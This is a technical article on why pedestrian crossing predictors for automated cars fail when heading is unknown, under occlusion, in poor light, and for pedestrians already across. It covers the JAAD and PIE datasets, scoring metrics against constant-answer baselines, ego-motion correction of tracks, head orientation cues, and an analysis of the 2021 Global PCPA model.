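# Why pedestrian crossing predictors fail: unknown heading, occlusion, poor light and pedestrians who have already crossed

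## What a pedestrian crossing predictor does and how it is scored

A pedestrian crossing predictor is a computer model that estimates whether a particular pedestrian will soon cross the road in front of a vehicle. It uses video from a camera in that vehicle, called the ego vehicle, and usually the vehicle's speed. Developers of automated cars want this estimate because a car that reacts only to people already in the road has to brake late and hard. Much of the research goes back to *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017), which released a dataset of pedestrians filmed from cars.

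Crossing predictors score well on the standard tests but fail repeatedly in four situations. A 2021 model that received the whole road scene as input made errors in all four. When the heading is unknown, the images do not show clearly which way the pedestrian is walking or, if standing, facing. Under occlusion, an object, a vehicle or another person hides all or part of the pedestrian, sometimes for only a few frames. In poor light, the body hardly stands out from the background. In the far-kerb case, a pedestrian who has finished crossing stands or walks near the opposite edge of the road and looks like someone about to cross.

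### From the camera to the planner

A woman walks along the pavement towards a zebra crossing as a car approaches. A detector finds her in each camera frame and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around her. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame into a track. The predictor receives only a short piece of the track, the observation window, which in the usual test lasts 16 frames, or about half a second. From this it estimates the probability that she will start to cross, typically one to two seconds after the window's last frame. The gap between that frame and the event is called the time to event. A threshold turns the probability into a yes or a no. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for instance, sets the threshold at 0.5. As the car drives on, the window slides forward and the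 predictor repeats the calculation.

The usual inputs have changed little since 2020, when Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2020), in *Pedestrian Action Anticipation using Contextual Feature Fusion in Stacked RNNs*, combined five of them in one network:

- the bounding boxes, written as displacement from the first position in the window
- the body pose, as the image coordinates of 18 joints
- an image crop of the pedestrian
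- a larger crop of the surroundings, with the pedestrian painted over in grey
- the speed of the ego vehicle

Later models often widen the scene context, for example with a map that assigns every pixel to road, pavement, vehicle or person.

Ego speed is a surprisingly useful cue, because the box around a standing pedestrian drifts across the image when the car moves, and a model without the speed cannot easily tell this drift from walking. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) tested cues one at a time with a vision-language model, which takes images and text together. For crossings two seconds ahead, a prompt with ego speed as its only cue had an F1 score (explained below) of 0.70, against 0.63 for a prompt with all seven cues. Some of this advantage may come from the people who drove the recording cars. If they had already begun to slow for somebody about to cross, the speed also reflects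 their judgement, and an automated car has no human driver to supply this information.

Most published tests skip detection and tracking and give the predictor boxes that annotators drew and linked into tracks. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) set up the standard benchmark, which works this way. Scores from these tests therefore don't show how a model copes when the detector misses a pedestrian or a track breaks off halfway. One exception is *MTF-Net* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which starts from boxes and poses that automatic detectors supply.

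Published running times also leave out detection and tracking. Landry and Akhloufi (2026), in *TrajFusionNet+*, report 197 milliseconds per prediction on a consumer graphics card, which covers only preparing the inputs and making the prediction. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 2.7 metres in that time.

The probability then goes to the planner, the part of the driving software that chooses speed and path, and can help it decide whether to yield or drive on. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) also proposed in *PIE* that a system could drop people it recognises as having no wish to cross from further processing and use its computing power on the rest.

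A planner needs steady predictions, though, because a car that acted on changing ones might brake, release and brake again. The usual scores do not measure this steadiness. In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) tested four models on successive windows for each pedestrian. The best, PedFormer, averaged 91% accuracy per pedestrian on the PIE dataset. Its accuracy fell to 80% when a pedestrian counted as correct only if the model was right in every window.

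Researchers disagree about whether one to two seconds is enough warning. Kotseruba and colleagues chose this range to leave some time for an emergency manoeuvre, and thought longer forecasts impractical because people in city traffic are too unpredictable. Accuracy on PIE already dropped by up to 20% as the time to event grew from one second to two. Vinkestijn and You argue that a vehicle should predict a crossing two to four seconds ahead, because a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds between 30 and 70 km/h. Only 14 of the 40 papers they surveyed tested predictions more than two seconds ahead.

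### The two main datasets

Nearly all scores in this field come from two datasets, JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving, 2017) and PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation, 2019). The same group at York University in Toronto made both.

| | JAAD | PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Place | North America and Eastern Europe | Toronto |
| Footage | 346 clips of 5–10 seconds | over 6 hours, continuous |
| Pedestrians with boxes | 2,786 | 1,842 |
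| Pedestrians with behaviour labels | 686 | 1,842 |
| Pedestrians who cross in front of the car | 495 (18%) | 512 (28%) |
| Average track | 140 frames | 401 frames |
| Ego speed | categories such as "moving slow" | measured, in km/h |

The counts vary slightly between sources, and York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* gives 519 crossers instead of 512. Behaviour labels record whether a person walks, stands, looks towards traffic or crosses, and the bounding boxes have a flag for partial or full occlusion. PIE contains only daytime footage, and the standard JAAD split excludes the night clips.

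JAAD comes in two versions, and comparing scores across them can be misleading. JAAD-beh contains only the 686 people with behaviour labels, most of whom cross. JAAD-all adds 2,100 others, who are mostly far from the road and easy to classify. Kotseruba and colleagues found that models scored 10 to 20% higher on JAAD-all. The extra bystanders raised the average, but the models did worse on people who cross, who matter most to a driver. The share of crossing samples that all three comparison models got wrong rose from 3% to 10%.

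### Wanting to cross and crossing

Papers use "intention prediction" and "action prediction" almost interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion. Rasouli and Kotseruba distinguish crossing intention, the pedestrian's wish to cross, from crossing action, the observable event of crossing in front of the ego vehicle. Intention is a state of mind that no camera can record, and a pedestrian may want to cross but still be waiting for a gap when the car has passed. Nearly all models with "intention" in their papers' titles, including TrajFusionNet+, predict the action.

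PIE has labels for both. For the intention labels, Rasouli and colleagues showed people short clips, each with one pedestrian marked, and asked, "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" Five viewers in a laboratory and ten online rated every clip on a five-step scale, and the average became the label. By this measure, 512 pedestrians wanted to cross and did so in front of the car, 898 wanted to but did not, and another 430 did not want to cross. Only two people crossed after viewers had judged that they did not want to. The labels are still human guesses, though remarkably consistent ones. JAAD's intention labels are much cruder because the annotators gave "no intention" to everyone they considered a bystander, and Rasouli and Kotseruba declined to use them.

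Intention is also very hard to predict. In the PIE test set, about 75% of the windows carry the label "wants to cross", so a model that always gave that label would be about 75% accurate. The best of the four models that Rasouli and Kotseruba tested reached 76%. When they trained PedFormer to predict both intention and action, it got both right in 63% of the windows and only the action right in another 23%.

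### The event frame

A benchmark whose windows end one to two seconds before an event must define an event for every pedestrian, including those who never cross. For a pedestrian who crosses in front of the ego vehicle, the event frame is the one in which the crossing starts. For everyone else, it is the last frame in which the pedestrian is visible.

"Not crossing" means only that the person did not cross in front of this car while the camera could film them. Somebody who steps out just after the car has passed is correctly labelled a non-crosser. The two groups also come from different moments of the encounter, because a non-crosser's window lies shortly before the person leaves the picture, often at its edge. A model could exploit that difference without learning anything about behaviour. Since a crosser's windows all end before the crossing begins, the benchmark does not test what a model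 would output for the same person a few seconds later, on the far kerb.

### Reading the scores

Suppose a predictor classifies 100 pedestrians, 18 of whom cross, the same share as in JAAD. The counts below are made up, but they give nearly the same scores that Landry and Akhloufi published for the full JAAD set.

| | Output "crossing" | Output "not crossing" |
|---|---|---|
| 18 who cross | 15 true positives | 3 false negatives |
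| 82 who do not cross | 8 false positives | 74 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of correct outputs: (15 + 74) / 100, or 89%. Precision is the share of "crossing" outputs that were right, 15 / 23 = 0.65, and low precision means a car that brakes for people who stay on the pavement. Recall is the share of actual crossers whom the predictor found, 15 / 18 = 0.83. The three false negatives are the dangerous errors. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

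F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

A rule that always outputs "not crossing" is right about all 82 non-crossers and misses all 18 people who step into the road, so its accuracy is 82% but its recall and F1 are zero. Any accuracy figure should be reported alongside this constant-answer baseline. An accuracy of 89% is only seven points higher than that of a rule that ignores the video. On PIE, where 28% of the pedestrians cross, the same rule has an accuracy of 72%.

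Two other measures use the probabilities directly and need no threshold. AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the share of non-crossers wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen crosser receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-crosser. A predictor that gives every pedestrian the same probability scores 0.5. Average precision ranks all pedestrians from highest to lowest probability, computes the precision at each crosser in the ranking, and averages those values. A random ranking scores roughly the share of crossers, here 0.18, so average precisions from groups with different shares are not directly comparable.

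AUC values from different papers may also measure different things. Rasouli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that in this task AUC reflects balanced accuracy, the mean of the success rates on crossers and on non-crossers. That holds if AUC is computed from the final yes-or-no outputs rather than from the probabilities. Landry and Akhloufi may have computed it this way, since they report an AUC of 0.86 and the table above gives a balanced accuracy of 0.87. By contrast, Rasouli and Kotseruba report a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUC of 0.94 for PedFormer on PIE.

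Some trained models give the same answer for nearly every pedestrian. Landry and Akhloufi retrained an older recurrent model by Yang and colleagues on JAAD and PIE together and tested it on JAAD. It had a recall of 1.00, an accuracy of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.50, the same scores as a rule that always outputs "crossing". Vinkestijn and You found the opposite problem when they retrained ViCross, a vision-language model. Predicting four seconds ahead on JAAD-beh, it had an accuracy of 0.70 but predicted almost no crossings. Always answering "not crossing" would have scored 0.66, because 66% of the windows showed non-crossers.

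### Scores in 2026

TrajFusionNet+, from September 2026, is among the best current predictors. These are its scores when Landry and Akhloufi trained and tested it on each dataset separately:

| Test set | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| JAAD-all | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

PedFormer had already reached the same accuracy and F1 on PIE in 2023, so progress on that benchmark has been slow.

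A car maker would not retrain its predictor for every city, so Landry and Akhloufi also trained a single model on both datasets. They had to leave out ego speed because JAAD does not give it in numbers. On PIE, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.74, probably mostly because of the missing speed, since a model trained on PIE alone without speed reached only 0.76. On JAAD, accuracy stayed at 0.89, but recall fell from 0.82 to 0.62, which means the model would miss about seven out of 18 people who step into the road. The missing speed cannot explain that drop, because leaving it out had not lowered recall on JAAD before.

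## Unknown heading: from early pose and motion cues to current models

A crossing predictor can estimate a pedestrian's heading, the direction of walking or facing, from the motion of the bounding box through the image, the pose of the body, and the direction of the head. All three cues can be unavailable in ordinary situations.

Someone standing at the kerb has no motion to measure, so only the body and head can show a heading. A distant pedestrian appears too small for any of these cues to be reliable. Through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 60 metres away is about 28 pixels tall, with a head about 4 pixels high. Even if the car is stationary, that person's bounding box moves only 12 or 13 pixels in half a second of walking across the view.

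A person walking straight towards or away from the camera barely moves sideways in the image, and the body has a similar outline from the front and back. A pose estimator can tell the two directions apart by finding the left and right shoulders, but if it swaps them, the heading is wrong by 180 degrees. People also do not always look where they are walking. Someone walking along the pavement may glance back at the traffic, and someone stepping into the road may be looking at a phone.

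### How the car's own motion distorts the track

Box motion looks like the most dependable cue for people who are walking, but the camera is moving too. Let X be the pedestrian's distance to the side of the camera, Z the distance ahead of it, and f the focal length in pixels. The pedestrian then appears at a horizontal distance u from the centre of the image:

u = fX / Z

As X and Z change, so does u. Writing X′ and Z′ for their rates of change, the quotient rule gives

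du/dt = f(X′Z − XZ′) / Z²

If the car drives straight ahead, X′ is the pedestrian's own sideways speed, while Z′ comes mostly from the car. In an example with f = 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian is 3 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), so Z′ = −10. If the pedestrian is standing still, X′ is zero and du/dt = 1,000 × 30 / 400 = 75 pixels per second, away from the centre of the image. If the pedestrian walks towards the car's path at 1.5 metres per second, X′Z and XZ′ are both −30, so they cancel and the pedestrian does not move sideways in the image. The pedestrian and the car still meet after two seconds, when X and Z both reach zero.

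| Pedestrian 3 m to the side, 20 m ahead | Sideways motion in the image |
|---|---|
| Stands still | 75 pixels/s outward |
| Walks towards the car's path at 1.5 m/s | none |
| Walks away from the car's path at 1.5 m/s | 150 pixels/s outward |
| Walks along the pavement towards the car at 1.5 m/s | 86 pixels/s outward |
| Walks along the pavement away from the car at 1.5 m/s | 64 pixels/s outward |

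The second row illustrates a rule sailors use, that a ship which keeps the same bearing as it gets closer is on a collision course. A model that relied only on sideways box motion would label the standing person as crossing and the crossing person as standing. It would also have trouble distinguishing the last two rows, where opposite headings differ by only about 11 pixels over half a second.

The size of the box helps a little. Rasouli, Rohani and Luo (2021), in *Bifold and Semantic Reasoning for Pedestrian Behavior Prediction*, argued that the corners of a box implicitly carry information about distance and camera motion that its centre lacks. But they also pointed out that people differ in height, which makes distances in the image ambiguous. A 1.2-metre child at 14 metres looks about as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 20 metres.

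Solving the equation for the pedestrian's real sideways speed shows what a proper correction needs:

X′ = (Z × du/dt + uZ′) / f

The term uZ′/f corrects for the car's forward motion. In the example it is 150 × (−10) / 1,000 = −1.5 metres per second, so a model that leaves it out is wrong by a full walking pace. Calculating it requires only the car's speed and the position of the box, whereas the other term also requires the distance Z. Turning adds another error, because a car that turns at 10 degrees per second shifts the whole image by roughly 175 pixels per second, and a speed reading does not show the turn. Such errors still occur in current models. In *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025), a standing person who seemed to drift caused an error in the model's prediction.

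### Stereo tracks and head direction in the 2010s

Early researchers dealt with this problem directly because their test cars had the equipment for it. Stereo cameras measured distance, and motion sensors recorded the car's movement. The standard dataset, from the car maker Daimler, contained 68 short staged sequences, each with one pedestrian who approached the kerb and did as instructed. *Will the Pedestrian Cross?* (Keller and Gavrila, 2014) was typical of the period. It forecast paths less than a second ahead from dense optical flow, an estimate of how every pixel moves between frames.

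Motion is a limited cue because it shows a change only after the pedestrian has made it. *Context-based Pedestrian Path Prediction* (Kooij, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) starts with a model that switches between walking and standing. On its own, this model detects a stop only after several measurements contradict walking. The paper therefore adds three possible reasons for stopping: the car and the pedestrian are on a collision course, the pedestrian has seen the car, and the kerb is near.

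The model used head direction to estimate how likely it was that the pedestrian had seen the car. Once that estimate was high, it stayed high even if the person looked away. If the head was too far away or in shadow, the detectors for all directions responded weakly, so head direction had little effect on the estimate. The model predicted the path one second ahead more accurately than the switching model alone, and slightly more accurately than a much slower method. *Context-based path prediction for targets with switching dynamics* (Kooij, Flohr and colleagues, 2019) developed the approach further.

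In *Pedestrian Intention Recognition using Latent-dynamic Conditional Random Fields*, Schulz and Stiefelhagen (2015) separated the contributions of motion and head direction in a small experiment. They corrected the tracks in the Daimler recordings for the car's motion, then trained one model to tell apart 18 people who crossed and 17 who stopped at the kerb. They trained another to tell apart 23 people who turned from the pavement into the road and 20 sequences of people walking straight on. For each task they compared position, velocity and head direction, separately and together, testing on each sequence in turn after training on the others.

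Head direction added no significant benefit when the model had to separate crossing from stopping, presumably because velocity already shows that a person is slowing down. For people turning into the road, however, a model with head direction alone outperformed one with velocity alone. These pedestrians hardly changed speed as they turned, but most looked at the approaching car first. The scenes were staged and there were only a few dozen sequences, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The sequences also included no one who started from a standstill.

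### Skeletons instead of corrected tracks

JAAD, released in 2017, contains real traffic filmed with a single camera, but lacks the distance and motion data that the older methods needed. Fang and López (2018), in *Is the Pedestrian going to Cross?*, did without this data and ignored the path of the box. They fitted a skeleton to each pedestrian and kept nine joints from the legs and shoulders. The legs show walking and stopping, and the legs and shoulders together indicate which way the body faces. They scaled the joint positions by the person's height and calculated 396 distances and angles per frame. These describe the body's shape rather than its place in the image, so the drift in the table above has little effect on them.

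A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, then classified each person as crossing or not crossing. Fang and López balanced the test set, so giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%.

| Input | One frame | 14 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | 80% | 88% |
| General image features | 68% | 70% |
| Both | 81% | 87% |

The skeleton was clearly the better input, and a single frame gave most of its benefit. But the task was easier than today's benchmark task, because the method had to identify what the person was doing in the last observed frame, not one or two seconds later. This difference mattered for people starting to cross from a standstill. In 14 such sequences, the method reliably recognised the crossing only about eight frames, or 250 milliseconds, after the person began to move, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 2.5 metres.

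*Context Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction using Factored Latent-Dynamic Conditional Random Fields* (Neogi, Hoy and colleagues, 2019) argues that motion and pose are good evidence of what a person is doing now but poor evidence of what they will do more than a second ahead. Adding the distance and speed of approaching vehicles let the model predict, on average at least half a second earlier, that a walker would stop at the kerb.

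### Taking the car's motion out again

Most newer networks receive bounding boxes and ego speed as separate inputs and have to learn the correction from examples. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *GTransPDM* that this was not enough and built an approximate correction into the input.

One method draws two fixed lines from the bottom corners of the image to a point in the middle, roughly where the edges of a straight road would run, and measures how each pedestrian's position changes relative to them. As the car approaches, a standing pedestrian moves outward and down the image, roughly along one of these lines. A pedestrian on a collision course can stay in the same column while moving down the image, and so moves further inside the line.

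To represent distance, Xie and colleagues used the percentage change in the area of the box from one frame to the next. In the example both boxes grow by about 3.4% per frame at 30 frames per second. Because the person's real size cancels out of this ratio, the child and the adult no longer cause confusion if they are equally far away. These are the F1 scores as the team changed the position features and left the rest of the model alone:

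| Position features | PIE | JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement and velocity of the box | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| + motion relative to the lines | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| + change in box area | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Estimated depth instead of box area | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The ten-point gain on JAAD is large, but the area cue doesn't account for all of it, since removing the skeleton while keeping that cue also lowered the score to 0.54. The last row shows a risk in using 3D position. Depth from a neural network worked as well as box area on PIE but much worse on JAAD, which Xie and colleagues attribute to occlusion and poor visibility. Their lines also suit a car driving straight, and the failures they list include pedestrians crossing parallel to the car's path while it turned.

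A model given only the car's speed and acceleration had no pedestrian track to correct, yet it reached an accuracy of 85% and an F1 score of 0.67 on PIE. Speed probably helped because the human drivers had already reacted to the pedestrian, so a better score after adding ego speed does not prove that a network has learned the geometry needed to correct a track.

Work from 2025 and 2026 adds more explicit geometry. *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network* (2025) describes a predictor that uses estimated depth maps of the whole scene and of the pedestrian. In MTF-Net, Rahman and colleagues added estimated depth and a map of object types together, and the F1 score on PIE rose from 0.87 to 0.90, so the share due to depth is unknown. They left the car's motion for future work. *TrajMamba* (2026), which forecasts future boxes instead of crossings, encodes the motion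 of the pedestrian and the car separately before relating the two.

Some methods recover the camera's motion from the video, which would suit datasets such as JAAD. *PCICF* (2025), a system for finding crossings in recorded video, uses a tracker that does this without vehicle sensors. The method in *Referring Multi-Object Tracking in Moving-Camera Videos via Global Motion Compensation* (2026) relies on the road being nearly flat. It estimates a homography from the lower half of the image. This matrix maps each point on the road to where it would appear in the next frame if only the camera had moved. Any remaining motion belongs to the object. The homography also accounts for the camera turning, but it holds only for points on the road, such as a pedestrian's feet. The method is meant for tracking objects that match a verbal description, and its value for crossing prediction has not yet been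 tested.

### Estimating body and head direction

Even a corrected track gives no heading for a person standing still, so other researchers have tried to measure orientation directly. In *On-Board Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Using Behavioral Features* (2022), Czech, Braun and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz gave a path predictor body orientation, head orientation and pose as three separate inputs. Head orientation has long been harder to detect than movement. *Action and intention recognition of pedestrians in urban traffic* (2018) reports 72% accuracy for head orientation on JAAD, against 85% for whether a person was moving.

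In September 2026, Li, Huang and colleagues reported a much higher accuracy, 97.35%, in *Lightweight Pedestrian Head-Orientation Recognition Network for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction*. They trained a small network to sort head images of 50 by 50 pixels into eight directions, 45 degrees apart, and most of its errors were between neighbouring directions. An older standard network, VGG-16, reached 97.23% on the same images, so the new design made little difference to accuracy.

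That score was measured on favourable images. They came from four existing collections, including one from an airport terminal and one of people on a coffee break. Li and colleagues discarded heads that were too unclear for a human to label, but those are the cases in which a car could not determine a pedestrian's heading. They showed only selected examples for JAAD and PIE, and did not test whether the directions improved crossing prediction.

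*FHPE-Net* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) includes head direction in a crossing predictor. It uses head direction instead of a full skeleton, which is hard to fit to distant or partly hidden people, and reached 90% accuracy on PIE. But it takes the absolute value of the head's angles before training, so a head turned 60 degrees to the left gives the same input as one turned 60 degrees to the right. This cue may therefore not distinguish a person at the kerb looking towards the road from one looking into a shop window. The model also received bounding boxes, vehicle speed and a map of the scene, which can produce a similar score without head direction. Xie and colleagues reached 92% on PIE with just position and vehicle motion.

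Other recent models use head direction as a secondary cue. *ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sorts pedestrians into left-facing and right-facing groups to identify those likely to cross together, and uses distance alone where head-direction labels are missing.

### Is head direction worth the trouble?

Fang and López thought that detecting the head probably does not help to predict crossing, and cited Schulz and Stiefelhagen's experiments as evidence. They also noted that the classifier in *Are They Going to Cross?* did no better when it concentrated on the head or the legs than when it used the whole body. Current scores seem to support them, since Landry and Akhloufi's TrajFusionNet+ is among the best predictors on PIE without using a skeleton or a separate head input.

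The value of the skeleton is also less certain than it looked in 2018. On the standard split of PIE, Xie and colleagues' model had an F1 score of 0.86 without the skeleton and 0.82 with it. When they divided the pedestrians at random into five groups and tested on each in turn, the skeleton raised the average F1 score from 0.80 to 0.82. At least on PIE, the skeleton's effect is small, and whether it helps or hurts depends on which pedestrians are used for testing.

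The objection is therefore reasonable for people who are already walking, but much weaker for people who are standing. The 2015 experiment that Fang and López cite showed no benefit for walkers who crossed or stopped and a clear benefit for walkers who turned into the road, but it excluded people who started from a standstill. A standing person's velocity is zero until the first step, and Fang and López's method, which used the legs and shoulders but not the head, was late for this group. An average over all pedestrians can hide this weakness unless a test also scores walking and standing people separately.

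A head turned towards the car is ambiguous. Li and colleagues treat it as an early sign of crossing, because people check the traffic before they step out. Kooij and colleagues treat it as a reason to expect the person to stop, because somebody who has seen the car can wait for it. Both are plausible, and the same glance may come before crossing or stopping. Head direction is therefore unlikely to show which will happen without the direction of the body and the distance and speed of the car. A simple experiment would measure its value by training a model on those other cues with and without head direction, using only people standing at the kerb, and comparing how many crossings each version predicts before the first step.

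## 2021: a predictor given the whole road scene, and where it failed

When a pedestrian's heading is unclear, the surroundings may still help predict what they will do. Someone at the edge of a zebra crossing is more likely to step out than someone at a bus stop, whichever way they face. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a predictor around this idea in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intention with Feature Fusion and Spatio-Temporal Attention*. They argued that earlier models lacked scene context and so failed when a pedestrian's direction was unknown, their body was hidden or visibility was poor. Their model, which later papers call Global PCPA, extended an existing model called PCPA.

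### PCPA and its narrow view of the road

Kotseruba and colleagues had published PCPA (pedestrian crossing prediction with attention) together with their benchmark. PCPA has four branches. The first takes a crop 1.5 times the size of the bounding box from each of the 16 frames and passes the crops through a 3D convolutional network, which detects patterns across neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring pixels. The other three process the bounding boxes, body pose and ego speed, although the speed branch was used only on PIE. Each of these three has a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that processes one frame at a time and updates a list of 256 numbers called its hidden state.

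Some frames matter more than others, for example the one in which a person starts to lean forward. PCPA therefore compares the hidden state after the last frame, h_m, with the state after every frame, h_i, using a matrix W that it learns in training:

α_i = exp(h_mᵀ W h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_mᵀ W h_j)

The weights α_i add up to one. The model uses them to compute a weighted sum of the hidden states, then combines the result with h_m. A second attention step weights the four branches in the same way, and a final layer produces the crossing probability. On the full JAAD set, the two attention steps together raised accuracy from 0.78 to 0.85 and F1 from 0.58 to 0.68.

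The crop shows little of the road, so Kotseruba and colleagues also tried other views on PIE:

| Image given to PCPA | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Pedestrian and close surroundings | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Whole frame | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The whole frame made almost no difference, and on JAAD the choice of view had a negligible effect. The scene may matter little, or PCPA may have been unable to use it. PIE has fewer than 5,000 training sequences, which is not many for learning both what roads, kerbs and vehicles look like and how pedestrians behave.

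### From the road scene to a probability

Yang, Zhang and colleagues did part of that learning in advance by giving their model a segmentation mask, in which a separate network labels each pixel as road, vehicle, person and so on. The mask keeps the layout of the scene but leaves out colour and texture, so it can mark a traffic light but not show whether the light is red. The segmentation network works from the same camera frames, so the mask cannot recover anything the camera did not record.

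The prediction then takes five steps:

1. For each of 16 frames, the model receives a crop of the pedestrian, the mask of the whole scene, the pose, the bounding box and the ego speed.
2. Convolutional networks turn each crop and each mask into a list of visual features.
3. GRUs read the visual features and the motion data frame by frame.
4. Attention steps give more weight to the most useful frames and inputs.
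5. The model fuses the weighted results into one crossing probability.

Besides the mask, Global PCPA differs from PCPA in how it processes the crops and fuses the inputs. It is also much larger and slower. In the paper on their own predictor, ADAPT, Rahman and colleagues list 61 million parameters and 71 milliseconds per prediction for Global PCPA, compared with 31 million and 39 milliseconds for PCPA.

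### The improvement over PCPA

On the full JAAD set, Global PCPA clearly beat PCPA when Yang, Zhang and colleagues ran both models. It did not beat the scores that Kotseruba and colleagues had published for PCPA:

| Full JAAD set | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PCPA, run by Yang, Zhang and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Global PCPA | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| PCPA, run by Kotseruba and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.68 |

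Two runs of the same model differ by nine points in accuracy, which is more than Global PCPA's seven-point gain. Running both models in one laboratory is still fairer than comparing numbers across papers, because the software and settings are more likely to match. But with this much variation, measuring the improvement would take several training runs of each model. On PIE the improvement looks small. Rahman and colleagues list an accuracy of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.80 for Global PCPA, against 0.87 and 0.78 for PCPA.

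On JAAD-beh, the subset of people with behaviour labels, Global PCPA had an accuracy of 0.62, an F1 of 0.74 and an AUC of only 0.54. PCPA's published scores on this subset were 0.58, 0.71 and 0.50.

### Comparing the model with a constant answer

To judge these accuracies, one needs to know how many of the test windows show people who cross. That share follows from the published precision P, recall R and accuracy A. If π is the share of crossers, the model misses (1 − R)π of all windows and raises false alarms in Rπ(1 − P)/P. The two kinds of error must add up to 1 − A, which gives

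π = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

The share is about 63% for the subset (P = 0.65, R = 0.85, A = 0.62) and about 18% for the full set (P = 0.51, R = 0.81, A = 0.83). Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not publish these shares or the counts below, which are recalculated from scores rounded to two decimals. Rounding alone means the share could be anywhere from 60 to 65% for the subset and from 17 to 18% for the full set.

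| Per 1,000 test windows | Behaviour subset | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Crossers found | 532 | 143 |
| Crossers missed | 94 | 33 |
| Non-crossers wrongly flagged | 286 | 137 |
| Non-crossers recognised | 88 | 687 |

Other counts roughly agree. Kotseruba and colleagues' breakdown of right and wrong answers implies that crossers make up 64% of windows in the subset and 19% in the full set. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022) counts pedestrians instead, and lists 402 crossers among 648 people in the subset (62%) and 490 among 2,580 in the full set (19%). Those two counts of crossers should be equal, though, because the full set should add only people who do not cross.

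With the recovered shares, Global PCPA can be set beside two rules that ignore the video:

| | Subset: accuracy | F1 | AUC | Full set: accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global PCPA | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Always "crossing" | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Always "not crossing" | 0.37 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.50 |

On the subset, always answering "crossing" is about as accurate as Global PCPA and has a slightly higher F1. On the full set, always answering "not crossing" comes within about a percentage point of the model's accuracy. The models in Kotseruba and colleagues' benchmark did poorly on the subset too, and none had an accuracy above 0.62.

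The two results have very different AUCs, 0.54 for the subset and 0.82 for the full set. Balanced accuracy calculated from the recovered counts gives the same values, so Yang, Zhang and colleagues probably computed AUC from the final yes-or-no answers. On the subset, the model answered "crossing" for 85% of the people who crossed, but also for about 76% of those who did not. A car that braked at every such answer would brake for about three out of four people who were near the road but did not cross. The model distinguished the two groups much better on the full set, where it flagged 81% of crossers and only 17% of non-crossers.

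The model may have learned little about the difficult cases. The extra bystanders in the full set are easy cases, especially when a mask shows where the road is. Unclear headings and hidden bodies matter most for people near the kerb, who make up most of the subset, and there the model was barely better than chance. This may be partly because the subset has only 324 training tracks, compared with 1,355 in the full set. Training on the full set and scoring people near the road separately would show how much the amount of training data matters.

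*Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (Yao, Atkins and colleagues, 2021) already reported results for a rule that always answers "not crossing". On the paper's JAAD test data, the rule had an accuracy of 0.79, the same as I3D, an established video network. The table also lists an F1 of 0.88 for the rule, but only because the score was calculated with "not crossing" as the class to detect.

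### How much the scene itself contributes

Global PCPA differs from PCPA in several ways, so the performance gap between them can't be attributed to the mask alone. A cleaner comparison changes only whether the model receives scene information.

*Local and Global Contextual Features Fusion for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2023) comes close to this on JAAD. The baseline model received only bounding boxes. Adding motion features raised AUC by 6% and F1 by 3%, while semantic information about the scene raised both by 12.5% over the baseline. The gain from scene information is sizeable, but a model given only boxes has a lot of room to improve. Removing the scene from a model that already has pose and speed would be a harder test.

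*Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) tested a model given only the pedestrian's location and the environment. Without the pedestrian's behaviour and the vehicle's motion, accuracy on the JAAD subset fell by 0.13, so the scene cannot replace those inputs.

Yao and colleagues tested which parts of the scene matter. Instead of a mask, their model received a list of detected objects with their positions relative to the pedestrian and, for traffic lights, the colour. They added one type of object at a time and measured how well the model recognised on PIE whether a person wanted to cross:

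| Added to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 |
| Zebra crossings | 0.83 |
| Traffic lights | 0.81 |
| Bus and train stops | 0.77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.73 |
| Motion of the ego vehicle | 0.73 |
| Other people and vehicles | 0.70 |
| All six | 0.83 |

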